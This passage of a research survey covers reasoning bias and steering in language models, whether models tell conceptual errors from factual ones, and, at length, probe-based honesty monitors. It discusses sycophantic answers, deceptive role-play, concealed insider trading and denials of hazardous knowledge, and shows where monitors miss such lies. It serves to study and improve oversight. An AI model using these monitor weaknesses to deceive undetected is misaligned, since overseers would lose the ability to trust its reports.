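A signal for "yes" explains why the directions overlap, but not why models with more overlap are more biased. This relationship may come partly from grouping the activations by the model's own answers. If the four types of argument were equally common, 68 per cent of those that Qwen2.5-32B called valid when answering immediately would have plausible conclusions, compared with 33 per cent of those it called invalid. Activity that only reflects plausibility would therefore become part of the "validity" direction, making up a larger part of it in more biased models. Researchers could avoid this by computing the validity direction separately for plausible and implausible conclusions and averaging the two.

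The results with written reasoning are stronger evidence against the overlap as the main cause of the bias. Written reasoning greatly reduced the bias in most models, but the cosine between the directions did not change significantly. If the overlap caused the bias by itself, the bias should have remained too. We would expect the overlap to remain if it is mostly a signal for "yes", since the model still has to approve or reject the argument after reasoning.

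The bias may instead enter earlier, while the model works out its verdict. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) summarises a study in which Kim, Valentino and Freitas traced how models process syllogisms. They found a three-stage route that carries out the inference, and additional parts of the attention steps that add information about believability. On this account, a model has a separate process for logic, but other processes interfere with it.

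To test for a "yes" signal directly, researchers could also ask "Is this argument invalid?" and "Is this statement false?", so that the model answers "yes" when it rejects the argument or statement. Averaging each direction over both versions of the question would cancel the signal. Replacing the answer words with letters wouldn't be enough, because the signal Lu and colleagues found doesn't depend on the words.

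Even if some overlap remained, it would not necessarily connect logic with fact. The plausibility task uses statements about categories, such as "all sedans are vehicles", and many of these are close to definitions. An overlap between the plausibility of such statements and logical validity would fit Frege's view that definitional truths belong with logical ones.

### Correcting the bias

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by moving the model away from judging plausibility. They subtracted a model's average activation in the plausibility task from its average activation in the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference at a single layer. They added the same values for every argument, so the change carried no information about which arguments were valid. In Qwen2.5-32B, it reduced the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072, while accuracy rose only slightly, from 81.62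 to 82.21 per cent.

These figures also show where accuracy changed. Overall accuracy here is the average across the four types of argument, and the content effect is accuracy on the types where plausibility favours the right answer minus accuracy on those where it favours the wrong one. Adding half the content effect to overall accuracy therefore gives the accuracy when plausibility helps, and subtracting half gives the accuracy when it misleads.

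| Qwen2.5-32B | Plausibility helps | Plausibility misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 99.0 | 64.2 |
| Answering at once, with the correction | 85.8 | 78.6 |
| After written reasoning | 99.3 | 89.9 |

The correction gained 14 points on arguments where plausibility misleads and lost 13 on arguments where plausibility helps, so it made the model less biased but hardly better at logic. Having the model write out its reasoning gained 26 points on the misleading arguments without any loss on the others.

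The published results for Qwen3-14B look much better, but one figure is doubtful. According to the paper, the correction lowered this model's content effect from 0.213 to 0.043 and raised its overall accuracy from 86.54 to 96.70 per cent. But an earlier table also gives 96.70 as the same model's accuracy with written reasoning. This could be a coincidence, but someone may have copied the wrong number. If the figure is right, the correction raised accuracy on the misleading arguments by 19 points without lowering it on the others. If overall accuracy stayed near 86.5 per cent, the correction raised accuracy on the misleading arguments by only about 8 points and lowered it by about as much on the others.

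Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tested other corrections on eight models with up to 9 billion parameters. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms and found that probes could read both validity and plausibility best in the third quarter of the layers. To build a correction, they subtracted the average activation behind a model's wrong answers from the average behind its right ones. In the smallest Llama model, adding this direction at the best strength and sign raised accuracy from 58 to 74 per cent and lowered the content effect from 44 points to 6. (Their score also counts a general preference for answering "valid" or "invalid", so it is not comparable with the 0.348 above.)

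This correction did not help two of the models at any strength when the prompt had no worked examples. Pushing one way along the direction generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and pushing the other way improved it on invalid ones. We would expect this if the direction mainly changed how likely the model was to answer "valid".

For these models, Valentino and colleagues also compared each new argument's activation with those of labelled examples, used the closest matches to decide whether the argument was valid, and pushed the model accordingly. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 78 to 93 per cent. This suggests that the activations contained information about validity that the model wasn't using in its answers. But the validity of a syllogism depends only on its form, and the examples and test arguments used the same set of forms. The closest matches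 may therefore have had the right label because they shared the new argument's form, which could happen even if the model hadn't judged whether the argument was valid.

The corrections without this extra step gave mixed results on other kinds of reasoning. On a test of deduction from several premises, accuracy rose by 4 and 3 points in two models and fell by 10 points in a third. On a test of whether models detect when formal logic and sensible inference differ, accuracy fell in two models and stayed the same in the third.

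Maraia and colleagues trained small neural networks to take a model's activation for a sentence such as "All flowers need water" and predict its activation for a version that replaces the ordinary words with letters, such as "All X need Y". They then moved the model's activation towards the prediction. They scored models by multiplying accuracy by one minus the bias. In English, the average score over six models rose from 58 to 97 out of 100, compared with 72 for written reasoning. The benefit was smaller in other languages, with an average score of 86 in six widely used languages and 68 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

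Written reasoning looks less effective in the study by Maraia and colleagues than in the earlier one by Bertolazzi and colleagues, partly because the models differ. Maraia and colleagues' average includes Mistral-7B, which scored only 34 with written reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B scored 82 in their study and 76 in the earlier one, after converting the earlier results to the same measure. But Qwen3-14B scored about 83 in their study and 95 in the earlier one, so the details of the prompts or settings probably matter too.

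### Does the bias come from training text?

Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models confuse validity with plausibility because of their training data. The valid arguments people write down usually have true premises, and therefore true conclusions, so models might learn to treat a true conclusion as a sign of validity.

The errors give this idea some support. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise, so models should rarely have seen one. When answering immediately, seven of the ten models did worse on valid arguments with implausible conclusions than on invalid arguments with plausible ones. Qwen2.5-7B got 29 per cent of these valid arguments right and 81 per cent of the invalid ones. But the older models that Lampinen and colleagues tested mostly made the opposite error, even though their training text presumably also contained few valid arguments with false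 premises.

Further training can reduce the bias. The 2026 SemEval workshop, which sets shared problems for language software, held a competition on judging syllogisms regardless of their content. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on syllogisms in which placeholders replaced the real-world terms. The model reached 96 per cent accuracy in English, with a content effect of about 2 points. This shows that training on form can largely remove the bias, but not that a lack of such training caused it. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on the same English task with a system that strips out the content of each syllogism and looks up the remaining form in a table of the 24 valid ones.

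A more direct test of the conjecture would use valid arguments with false premises but true conclusions, such as "All fish are mammals; all dogs are fish; therefore all dogs are mammals." If models have trouble because they rarely see valid reasoning from false premises, they should often reject this argument. If only the plausibility of the conclusion influences them, they should accept it.

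## Does a model treat a conceptual error differently from a factual one?

"A quadruped has two legs" and "A horse has two legs" are both false. The first is a conceptual error because it contradicts the meaning of "quadruped", while the second is a factual error about horses. A truth probe that works on both kinds of statement should give both sentences low scores, but this wouldn't show whether the model's activations also differ between the two kinds of error.

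The text a model is trained on doesn't mark which errors are conceptual. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) points out that analytic and empirical statements appear in the same text, with no label on either. But people react differently to conceptual and factual errors, as Grice and Strawson argued with their example of the three-year-old, and those reactions could show up in what people write. The closest research so far is about strange events rather than false definitions.

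### Impossible and inconceivable events

Baking a cake in a freezer is impossible because of how heat works, but people can imagine a world where it happens. It is much harder to imagine baking one inside a sigh. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) call events like the second inconceivable. They wrote 70 beginnings, such as "baking a cake inside", and gave each one an ending from each of four categories. They asked 149 people to sort the descriptions into "probable", "improbable", "impossible" and "nonsense", and 50 people to rate how likely the events were from 0 to 100.

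| Category | Example | People who chose the matching label (per cent) | Average rated likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Baking a cake inside an oven | 96 | 92.2 |
| Improbable | Baking a cake inside an airfryer | 55 | 45.6 |
| Impossible | Baking a cake inside a freezer | 63 | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | Baking a cake inside a sigh | 83 | 4.2 |

People usually distinguished impossible events from inconceivable ones, although they rated both as about equally unlikely, so they can't have been sorting events only by how likely they seemed. Hu and colleagues suggest a comparison with a computer program that calculates square roots, which can work on the number 45 but will reject the word "dog" as the wrong type of input. An inconceivable event may cause a similar failure in the mind, which would make it different in kind from an impossible one.

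The experiment doesn't establish this. Both ratings are so close to zero that the scale could hide a small difference, and people might still agree on which inconceivable events are the least likely. The participants also saw definitions and examples of the categories and had to pass eight practice trials, so the results show that people can draw the distinction, but not that they do so unprompted. The boundary isn't sharp either, since people called 24 per cent of the impossible events nonsense and 16 per cent of the inconceivable ones impossible.

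### What sentence probabilities show

Hu and colleagues then measured how unexpected language models found the same endings. The measure is called surprisal:

S = −log P(ending | beginning)

In three GPT-2 models and two Llama 3 models, average surprisal per token rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings. Rare words don't explain the rise, because the inconceivable endings were more common in a 2.6-trillion-token collection of text than the other three types. Counting word sequences in that collection did not separate the four categories either. The models had apparently learned something more general than which phrases people have already written.

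However, this pattern is fragile. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) found that models were good at preferring "The teacher bought the laptop" to "The laptop bought the teacher". The models were less reliable at preferring the likelier event when both were possible, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by using words that are misleadingly related to the rest of the sentence. In one pair, a cure for a disease "was discovered by the guest" or "by the medication". The first version is odd but possible, while the second is impossible even though "medication" is closely related to "cure" and "disease". Every model tested, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, gave the impossible sentence the higher probability in at least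 half of such pairs. In a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, accuracy on these pairs never rose above chance at any size or stage of training.

Surprisal doesn't reliably identify the type of fault in a sentence either. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) tested eight models in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* and found that sentences with odd meanings consistently had higher surprisal than ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues had found the opposite, with ungrammatical endings such as "chilling a drink using onto" having even higher surprisal than inconceivable ones. A sentence's probability is a single number that depends on how common its words are, how well they suit the topic and whether the event could happen, so we can't tell from a low value which of these is responsible.

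### Looking inside the model

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the four categories in models' activations instead. They took pairs of sentences from Hu's dataset, such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh", and recorded the activation at the final full stop of each. For each of the six pairs of categories, they built a difference vector by subtracting one category's mean activation from the other's, the same method used to build a truth probe from true and false statements. They used whichever layer worked best on held-out sentences. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which one's activation lay further along the vector.

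The study covered 11 models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, and tested the vectors on three further datasets. In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probabilities on every pair of categories in those datasets.

This largely answers the results of Michaelov and colleagues. Their impossible sentences count as inconceivable in this scheme because they give a lifeless thing a role that only a living one can fill. In one test pair, scientific research "was funded by the microscope" or "by the traveler". The wrong sentence in such pairs systematically got the higher probability, but the difference vectors reliably identified the right one. They also did so for pairs like the one about the teacher and the laptop, whose sentences contain the same words in a different order. A model can therefore represent an event as nonsensical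 and still give it a higher probability than a sensible one.

Results for the smaller models were mixed. Sentence probabilities beat the vectors at distinguishing probable sentences from inconceivable ones, perhaps because these models had no single direction that covered both baking inside a sigh and laptops buying teachers. But the change at about 2 billion parameters may not be due to size alone, because four of the six smaller models are versions of GPT-2, which is older and was trained on far less text than the Llama models.

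The distinctions emerged in the same order whether Lepori and colleagues compared small models with large ones, early layers with late ones, or early stages of training with later ones:

1. inconceivable events from all the others
2. probable from impossible events
3. probable from improbable events
4. improbable from impossible events.

Young children also have trouble with the last of these. The mismatch between "baked inside" and "a sigh" may be easy to learn from which words tend to go together, as Lepori and colleagues suggest, so these results don't establish that models learn conceptual boundaries before they learn facts about the world.

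The vectors also predicted how people would classify events. For each sentence, the researchers measured its position along three of the vectors and used logistic regression, fitted on the other sentences, to predict the share of people who would call the event possible. These are some of the predictions based on Gemma-2-9B:

| Someone is about to... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from difference vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
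|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The sentence probabilities hardly distinguish cleaning a cloud from cleaning a road, while the vectors come close to matching people's answers. The vectors have some advantage because they provide three numbers per sentence instead of one, but three random directions also did worse than the vectors.

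### The weakest link

The vector that separates impossible from inconceivable events matters most for conceptual errors, but it has the weakest support. Lepori and colleagues could test how well it classifies sentences only on the dataset they built it from, because none of the three further datasets contains both categories. In that dataset, the inconceivable endings are abstract ("a sigh", "yesterday", "applause"), while most of the impossible ones in the published examples are physical ("a freezer", "fire", "a leaf"). A vector that only detected abstract words would separate the two categories equally well.

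A sentence's position along this vector correlated with how easily people could picture the sentence and how much it made them think of physical objects. Lepori and colleagues suggest that imagination may be what separates the two categories, but the correlations are also consistent with a vector that tracks abstract words. A better test would compare inconceivable events described without abstract nouns, such as a refrigerator giggling, with impossible ones, such as a hamster lifting a refrigerator.

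Steering gives some evidence that the vectors affect what a model writes. Gemma-2-2B normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon". Steering it towards the impossible produced "video game", and steering it towards the inconceivable produced "smile". But when Llama-3.2-3B was steered towards the inconceivable, it still wrote that a ball was hit with a "bat". The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and they compared steering only with no steering, not with steering in a random direction.

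### From nonsense to false definitions

Even a perfect vector for inconceivable events might not respond to false definitions, because "inconceivable" here means that a verb has the wrong sort of subject or object. "A bachelor is a married man" doesn't have this fault, since men can be married. The four categories also leave out most factual errors, such as "Berlin is the capital of France", which is false but breaks no law of nature. The work on events therefore makes it plausible that models represent different ways a sentence can be wrong, but it doesn't show that they separate definitions from facts.

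Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, came closer by testing contradictions. Lee wrote 17 philosophical puzzles in four wordings each and paired each puzzle with a similar sentence that makes sense. For example, one puzzle describes an object that is completely red and not red at once, and its sensible counterpart describes an object that is red on one side only. Gemma 3 4B had to label each of the 85 sentences as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined (raising a real question without contradicting itself).

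The model chose the expected label for only 55 per cent of the sentences. It labelled 58 of them paradoxes, including half of the 24 contradictions. A probe separated coherent sentences from the rest with 0.79 accuracy, averaged over the two groups, while classifiers given only the wording scored about 0.5, which is chance. But the activations did not form a separate cluster for each label, and the model seemed to detect errors more readily than it identified their type.

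These sentences include no ordinary factual errors, so they can't show whether the model distinguishes such errors from contradictions. Lee's revised title for the paper is *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language*. If the title's claim is right, it is important evidence that models distinguish between kinds of error, but establishing it would require comparing impossible sentences with plain falsehoods. The result would apply to conceptual errors only if the impossible sentences included false definitions.

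A direct test could use sets of four sentences that end in the same words:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A biped has two legs. | A quadruped has two legs. |
| Fact | A penguin has two legs. | A horse has two legs. |

Training a probe to tell the two false sentences apart wouldn't be enough, because it might only learn that "quadruped" is a technical word. "Biped" is technical too, so subtracting the true sentence from the false one in each row should remove most of this difference:

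d = (h_quadruped − h_biped) − (h_horse − h_penguin)

If falsehood changes the activations in the same way for definitions and facts, d should average about zero over many such sets. If d points in a consistent direction, and that direction also identifies conceptual errors about shapes or family relationships, the model's activations distinguish conceptual errors from factual ones. The directions that Ying and colleagues found for single kinds of truth could reflect this distinction, but they could equally reflect features of the datasets. No one appears to have published a test that separates false definitions, false facts and false logical statements while controlling for wording in this way.

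### Training on definitions and on a contradiction

In *When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object*, Amouhadi (2026) tried to compare the two kinds of truth through training. Amouhadi trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B on 950 definitions and tautologies, such as "Every dog is a canine" and "If it is raining, it is raining", and another on 110 examples describing an invented object, Artifact Alpha, as both a square and a circle. Amouhadi then asked both versions and the original model about the object, 500 times each.

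Before training on the contradiction, the model suggested a shape combining the two shapes, such as a cylinder, in 9 per cent of its answers. After training, this fell to 1 per cent, while answers naming only one of them rose from 4 to 31 per cent. Amouhadi concludes that the training suppressed the model's ability to resolve the contradiction creatively.

The experiment can't show how models treat conceptual and factual truths, because neither version of the model learned empirical facts. Amouhadi presents the contradiction, a square circle, as the counterpart to analytic training, but people can reject a square circle without observing anything. The two versions also differed in other ways. The one trained on the contradiction had a learning rate ten times as high, and only its training sentences mentioned the object in the questions. The results table leaves out the version trained on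 definitions, so readers can't compare the two.

Even the main finding has a simpler explanation. "Artifact Alpha is a square" follows from what the model learned, so a model that names only one shape may just be repeating half of its training. Amouhadi also reports that a classifier could tell with 100 per cent accuracy which version of the model had produced a final-layer activation, but this doesn't identify the kind of statement the model was processing. A fairer experiment would teach three versions the same number of sentences about Artifact Alpha. One would learn that it is a square with four sides, another that it is a square that weighs two kilograms, and the third that it is a square that is a circle.

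### Which truths will a model give up?

If definitions and logical laws have a special status in a model, they might be harder to overwrite than facts. Quine would instead expect a belief of any kind to be harder to overwrite when more beliefs depend on it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how deeply models accept false claims in *Believe It or Not*. For each of 24 claims, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. They checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, defended it when challenged and represented it like a true statement. They sorted the claims by plausibility, from recent events that could easily have happened to obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

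Models usually accepted the plausible claims they were trained on, but accepted obvious falsehoods inconsistently. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet recognised it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. The probability a model gave to a false claim before training explained about 60 per cent of the variation in success on most tests. The law of gravity is an empirical truth, so models can strongly resist factual errors as well as errors of definition or logic. This fits Quine's picture, although it doesn't rule out that models resist errors about some kinds of truth more than others.

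Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used the same four levels of plausibility for about ten thousand false claims. They trained a single model to accept any claim placed in a special part of its prompt. To check whether the model still rejected a claim internally, they translated its activations into words and counted terms such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". These terms appeared often when the original model read a false claim, but rarely when the trained model did. The same method could be a quick way to test whether a model distinguishes conceptual errors from factual ones, by checking whether "contradiction" appears more for "A quadruped has two legs" and "incorrect" more for "A horse has two legs".

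Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. In all four subjects, the model learned to give wrong answers to new questions, but when shown a correct and a wrong answer as options, it still tended to assign the correct one a higher probability. The results for mathematics were therefore not very different from those for trivia. But the mathematical questions were word problems, and a model can learn to get these wrong without giving up any law of arithmetic.

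The most direct comparison of definitions with facts comes from model editing, which changes selected weights to overwrite one piece of knowledge at a time. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a dataset for replacing definitions, such as that of "publisher". *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) then used an editing method called ROME on both definitions and facts. For the same number of edits, changing definitions worked less well than changing facts, and performance fell faster as edits accumulated.

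This seems to show that definitions resist revision, but the length of the edit could also explain it. Editing a fact may mean replacing one name, while editing a definition means replacing a whole phrase. Slocum and colleagues found that a similar method worked best when the text being changed was only a few tokens long.

Editing a concept's definition also failed to stop the model from assigning the old examples to that concept. If the model had used the definition to classify Victoria University Press as a publisher, changing the definition should have changed the classification. The model may therefore store the definition and the examples as separate associations, which fits the prediction that definitions group with facts. But edits to facts often fail to carry over to related questions too, so the editing method may explain the result.

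No published study appears to have compared how hard it is to train models to reject definitions, facts and logical laws. A fair comparison would use false claims to which the model assigns similar probabilities before training, since that probability predicts much of the outcome, and would use the same number of documents for each.

Researchers would also need to check whether training on "A fortnight is three weeks" had given the model a false belief about fortnights or a new meaning for the word, which is the distinction Grice and Strawson drew against Quine. They could ask about the Wimbledon tennis tournament, which lasts a fortnight. A model with a false belief should still say that the tournament lasts a fortnight, and infer that this is three weeks. A model that has learned a new meaning should say that it lasts two weeks, and deny that this is a fortnight.

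## What follows for building an honesty monitor?

An honesty monitor is a probe that runs while a model answers people. It computes a score from the activations behind each answer and flags the answer if the score crosses a preset threshold, so that a person or a second model can check it. A linear probe's score is only a weighted sum, so the monitor adds very little computation, and it might catch lies that can't be detected from the text.

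Researchers have mostly trained truth probes on statements that people or other models wrote, but an honesty monitor has to classify the model's own answers, including misleading ones.

### Truth is not honesty

A statement is true if it fits the world, and honest if it fits what the speaker takes to be true. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia:

| What the model writes | True? | Honest? |
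|---|---|---|
| "Sydney is the capital", in an ordinary answer | No | Yes |
| "Canberra is the capital", after an instruction to answer wrongly | Yes | No |

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a statement as a lie only if it is false and the model believes it to be false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the model believe the statement to be false, even if it happens to be true. The second definition suits a monitor better, because activations can only reflect what the model has learned. Models believe the truth about facts as simple as the capital of France, so a probe that succeeds on them could be detecting either truth or belief.

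"Belief" here is a practical notion. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence for it: the conversation clearly supports the claim, the model asserts it once the researchers remove any pressure to lie, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it. Cooney and colleagues point out that this makes testing somewhat circular, because establishing what a model believes is a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test monitors only on lies that some other method can find.

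A test set of lies about logic should include only inferences that the model gets right when nothing pushes it to answer wrongly, because a model has no hidden belief about an inference it can't work out.

### Changing an answer to please the user

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) when Ying and colleagues tested them on sycophantic answers, in which a model goes along with the user's opinion.

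To build this set, they first asked the model multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then asked again, adding a short biography that presented the user as an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, and stated the user's preferred answer. The model switched to the user's answer 8.5 per cent of the time. They labelled each switch a "lie" and paired it with an honest answer, which the model gave to the same question when the same expert preferred its original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish the lies from the honest answers.

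Some of these switches may not be lies. Someone who defers to a physics professor on a physics question may have sincerely changed their mind, and the model switched more often when it had been less confident or had originally been wrong. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions the model had first answered correctly, but a model can also sincerely abandon a correct answer. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false in the conversation where it makes it, and an answer from an earlier, separate conversation doesn't establish that.

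The format could also explain some of the failure. The probes were trained on complete sentences such as "Peter Pan can fly", while the sycophantic answers had the form "I believe the best answer is (D)", where only the letter matters. A simple control would test the same probes on right and wrong letters with no expert in the prompt. If they failed too, the problem would be the format rather than the sycophancy.

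The questions come from subjects as different as formal logic, anatomy and virology. Simply reporting the scores by subject could therefore also show whether the kind of truth matters for lies, although some subjects may have too few switched answers.

### Instructions to be dishonest

In Ying and colleagues' other difficult set, each example begins with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, followed by a true or false statement as the model's reply. The researchers label the true statements as lies and the false ones as honest because the user expects falsehoods. This departs from both definitions of lying, since the reply "Paris is the capital of France" matches the model's belief, whatever the user expected.

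Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 here as well. If they had tracked only truth and the instruction hadn't affected them, they would have scored close to 0 under these reversed labels. A probe trained on this set scored only about 0.28 on plain truths, because the labels had trained it to score false statements higher than true ones. With the labels swapped, its score would be about 0.72.

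One possible reason for the near-chance scores is that the original training data combined truth with obedience. For every kind except the ethical one, the user had asked for a fact, so true statements did what the user wanted and false ones didn't. Suppose the activations had one number for truth and one for compliance with the request (the values are invented):

| Request | Statement | Activation | Label in the study |
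|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me a fact | True | (1, 1) | Honest |
| Tell me a fact | False | (−1, −1) | Lie |
| Pretend to be dishonest | True | (1, −1) | Lie |
| Pretend to be dishonest | False | (−1, 1) | Honest |

A difference-of-means probe fitted on the first two rows has the direction (2, 2). It gives the last two statements the same score, 0, so its AUROC on them is 0.5.

The example also shows why we should be careful in interpreting the success of the probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all their sets together. With the study's labels, a probe fitted on all four rows has the direction (0, 2). It classifies everything correctly, but it detects only compliance. If we label the statements by what the model believes, the direction becomes (2, 0), which detects only truth. The real joint probe can't rely on compliance alone, because it also worked on the sycophantic answers, where the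 model always agrees with the user. But anyone building a monitor has to decide what counts as a lie before training it, since the labels determine what it detects.

There is good evidence that compliance with instructions distorts the scores of existing probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" and required the answer in square brackets. They compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Nearly all the earlier probes they tested scored the wrong answers as more truthful. One trained on plain facts about cities and translations had an AUROC of 0.07.

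They also had models play characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when the true answers came from the assistant and the false ones from the character. But a probe could get those scores just by detecting the character's instructions. When the researchers placed both answers after the same instructions, one probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

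Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts, with and without "not", and on questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly, where a true answer meant disobeying the instructions. The new probe scored 0.98 on the role-play answers that used the same instructions. It was still linear, so the improvement came mainly from the choice of examples.

### Before and after chat training

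Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, may make sycophantic answers harder to detect. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements, then tested them on sycophantic answers. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions.

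Two Qwen models showed the same change only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more strongly than in their main experiments. The effect therefore depends partly on how they fitted the probe.

Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift could explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. It could equally be a result of the sycophancy, or of something else that post-training changes. In any case, developers have reason to retest a monitor after each round of training, because a probe that worked on one version of the model may work less well on the next. Even the base models' 0.74 would be too low for a useful monitor.

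### One threshold for several kinds

Because AUROC depends only on ranking, a probe can score 1.0 on each kind of truth and still make a poor monitor. Suppose true definitions score 3 and false ones 1, while true logical statements score 0.5 and false ones −1. A monitor that flags everything below 2 will flag every logical truth along with the falsehoods. No single threshold separates all the truths from all the falsehoods, because true logical statements score lower than false definitions. If we pool equal numbers of all four types, the AUROC drops to 0.75.

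Ying and colleagues report AUROC separately for each dataset, so a shift of this kind would not show up in those results. Accuracy, however, depends on where the boundary lies, so such a shift could partly explain why the first direction shared by all their datasets was least accurate on logical statements.

Changes in the type of lie have caused probes to miss lies. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on answers in which a model falsely denied knowing something. The probe usually ranked lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.936), but when its threshold was set to flag 1 per cent of answers to ordinary instructions, it flagged none of the 139 lies.

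The obvious remedy is a separate threshold for each kind of statement. In the example, a threshold of 2 would work for definitions and −0.25 for logical statements. But the monitor would first have to identify each statement's kind, and it would apply the wrong threshold when it got the kind wrong. Even a person would have trouble deciding whether "Water is H₂O" is a definition or a fact.

Hollinsworth and colleagues use a method that may avoid this step. They add a question after the model's answer, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and run the probe twice, once with "Yes" as the reply and once with "No". The monitor uses the difference between the two scores, so anything about the subject that raises or lowers both equally cancels out. This could include the kind of truth. They designed the method to remove effects of context in general and don't report testing it on definitional,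 empirical and logical statements separately.

### When lies are rare

Most of what a model says is presumably honest, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 statements are lies, and that a monitor catches 90 per cent of the lies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest statements. It raises 90 true alarms and 99 false ones, so fewer than half of its alarms are correct. In general, if a share p of statements are lies, and the monitor catches a share c of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

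share of alarms that are correct = cp / (cp + f(1 − p)).

If only 10 of the 10,000 statements were lies, the same monitor would raise 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones.

The problem also grows with the length of an answer. If a monitor checks 50 honest statements in an answer and has an independent 1 per cent chance of flagging each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent.

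AUROC is a poor guide to how a monitor would perform in practice because it averages over all thresholds, while a practical monitor can use only the strictest ones. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false claims had an excellent AUROC of 0.979. It caught 57 per cent of the cases at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, but only 19 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. (The probe read the activations of one model as it processed another model's transcripts, so it could not have detected the beliefs of the model that wrote them.) If 100 of 10,000 statements were lies, the probe would give 57 true and 198 false alarms at the 2 per cent rate, and 19 true and 99 false alarms at the 1 per cent rate. With the stricter threshold, the monitor would miss more lies and a larger share of its alarms would be false.

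Small mistakes in setting a threshold can also distort published results. Cooney and colleagues found that the code for a well-known earlier probe had set its threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of each answer's average score. That probe had reportedly caught at least 96 per cent of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. After the correction, it caught 73 per cent.

### Lies of an unfamiliar sort

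Monitors often fail on lies that differ from those in their training data. The most widely used test of this is Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues introduced in 2025. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers generated by four models. Al Zami and colleagues report the scores on Llama-3.3-70B of one of the benchmark's probes, which was trained on statements paired with instructions to be honest or dishonest.

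| What the model does | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Tries to convince the user of something false about itself | 1.00 |
| Misjudges a factual statement because the prompt tells it to deceive | 0.95 |
| Conceals insider trading | 0.93 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender, after training to keep it secret | 0.45 |
| Picks an answer it doesn't believe to a hazardous question | 0.41 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 |

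Reading a later layer doesn't solve the problem. When Al Zami and colleagues trained a similar probe at layer 40 instead of layer 20, the score on denials of hazardous knowledge rose from 0.12 to 0.94, but the score on insider trading fell from 0.93 to 0.34.

Even the 0.94 is less impressive than it looks. Of the 139 lies about hazardous knowledge, 125 said the model didn't know the answer, while most of the honest replies said it did. A rule that flags every claim of ignorance, without reading any activations, gets an AUROC of 0.92. To control for this, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The probe's score fell to 0.78, only slightly above the 0.73 that the best random directions reached.

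Goyal, Cen and Ho found a similar gap across four models in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They trained small neural networks, called probes, on answers from models prompted to deceive. With the most data and the fullest access to the models' layers, the probes averaged 0.99 on new examples of the same type of lie and 0.67 on other types. Adding training examples slightly raised the first score but, on average, slightly lowered the second. The extra examples were all of one type, so they may have helped the probes learn features specific to that type.

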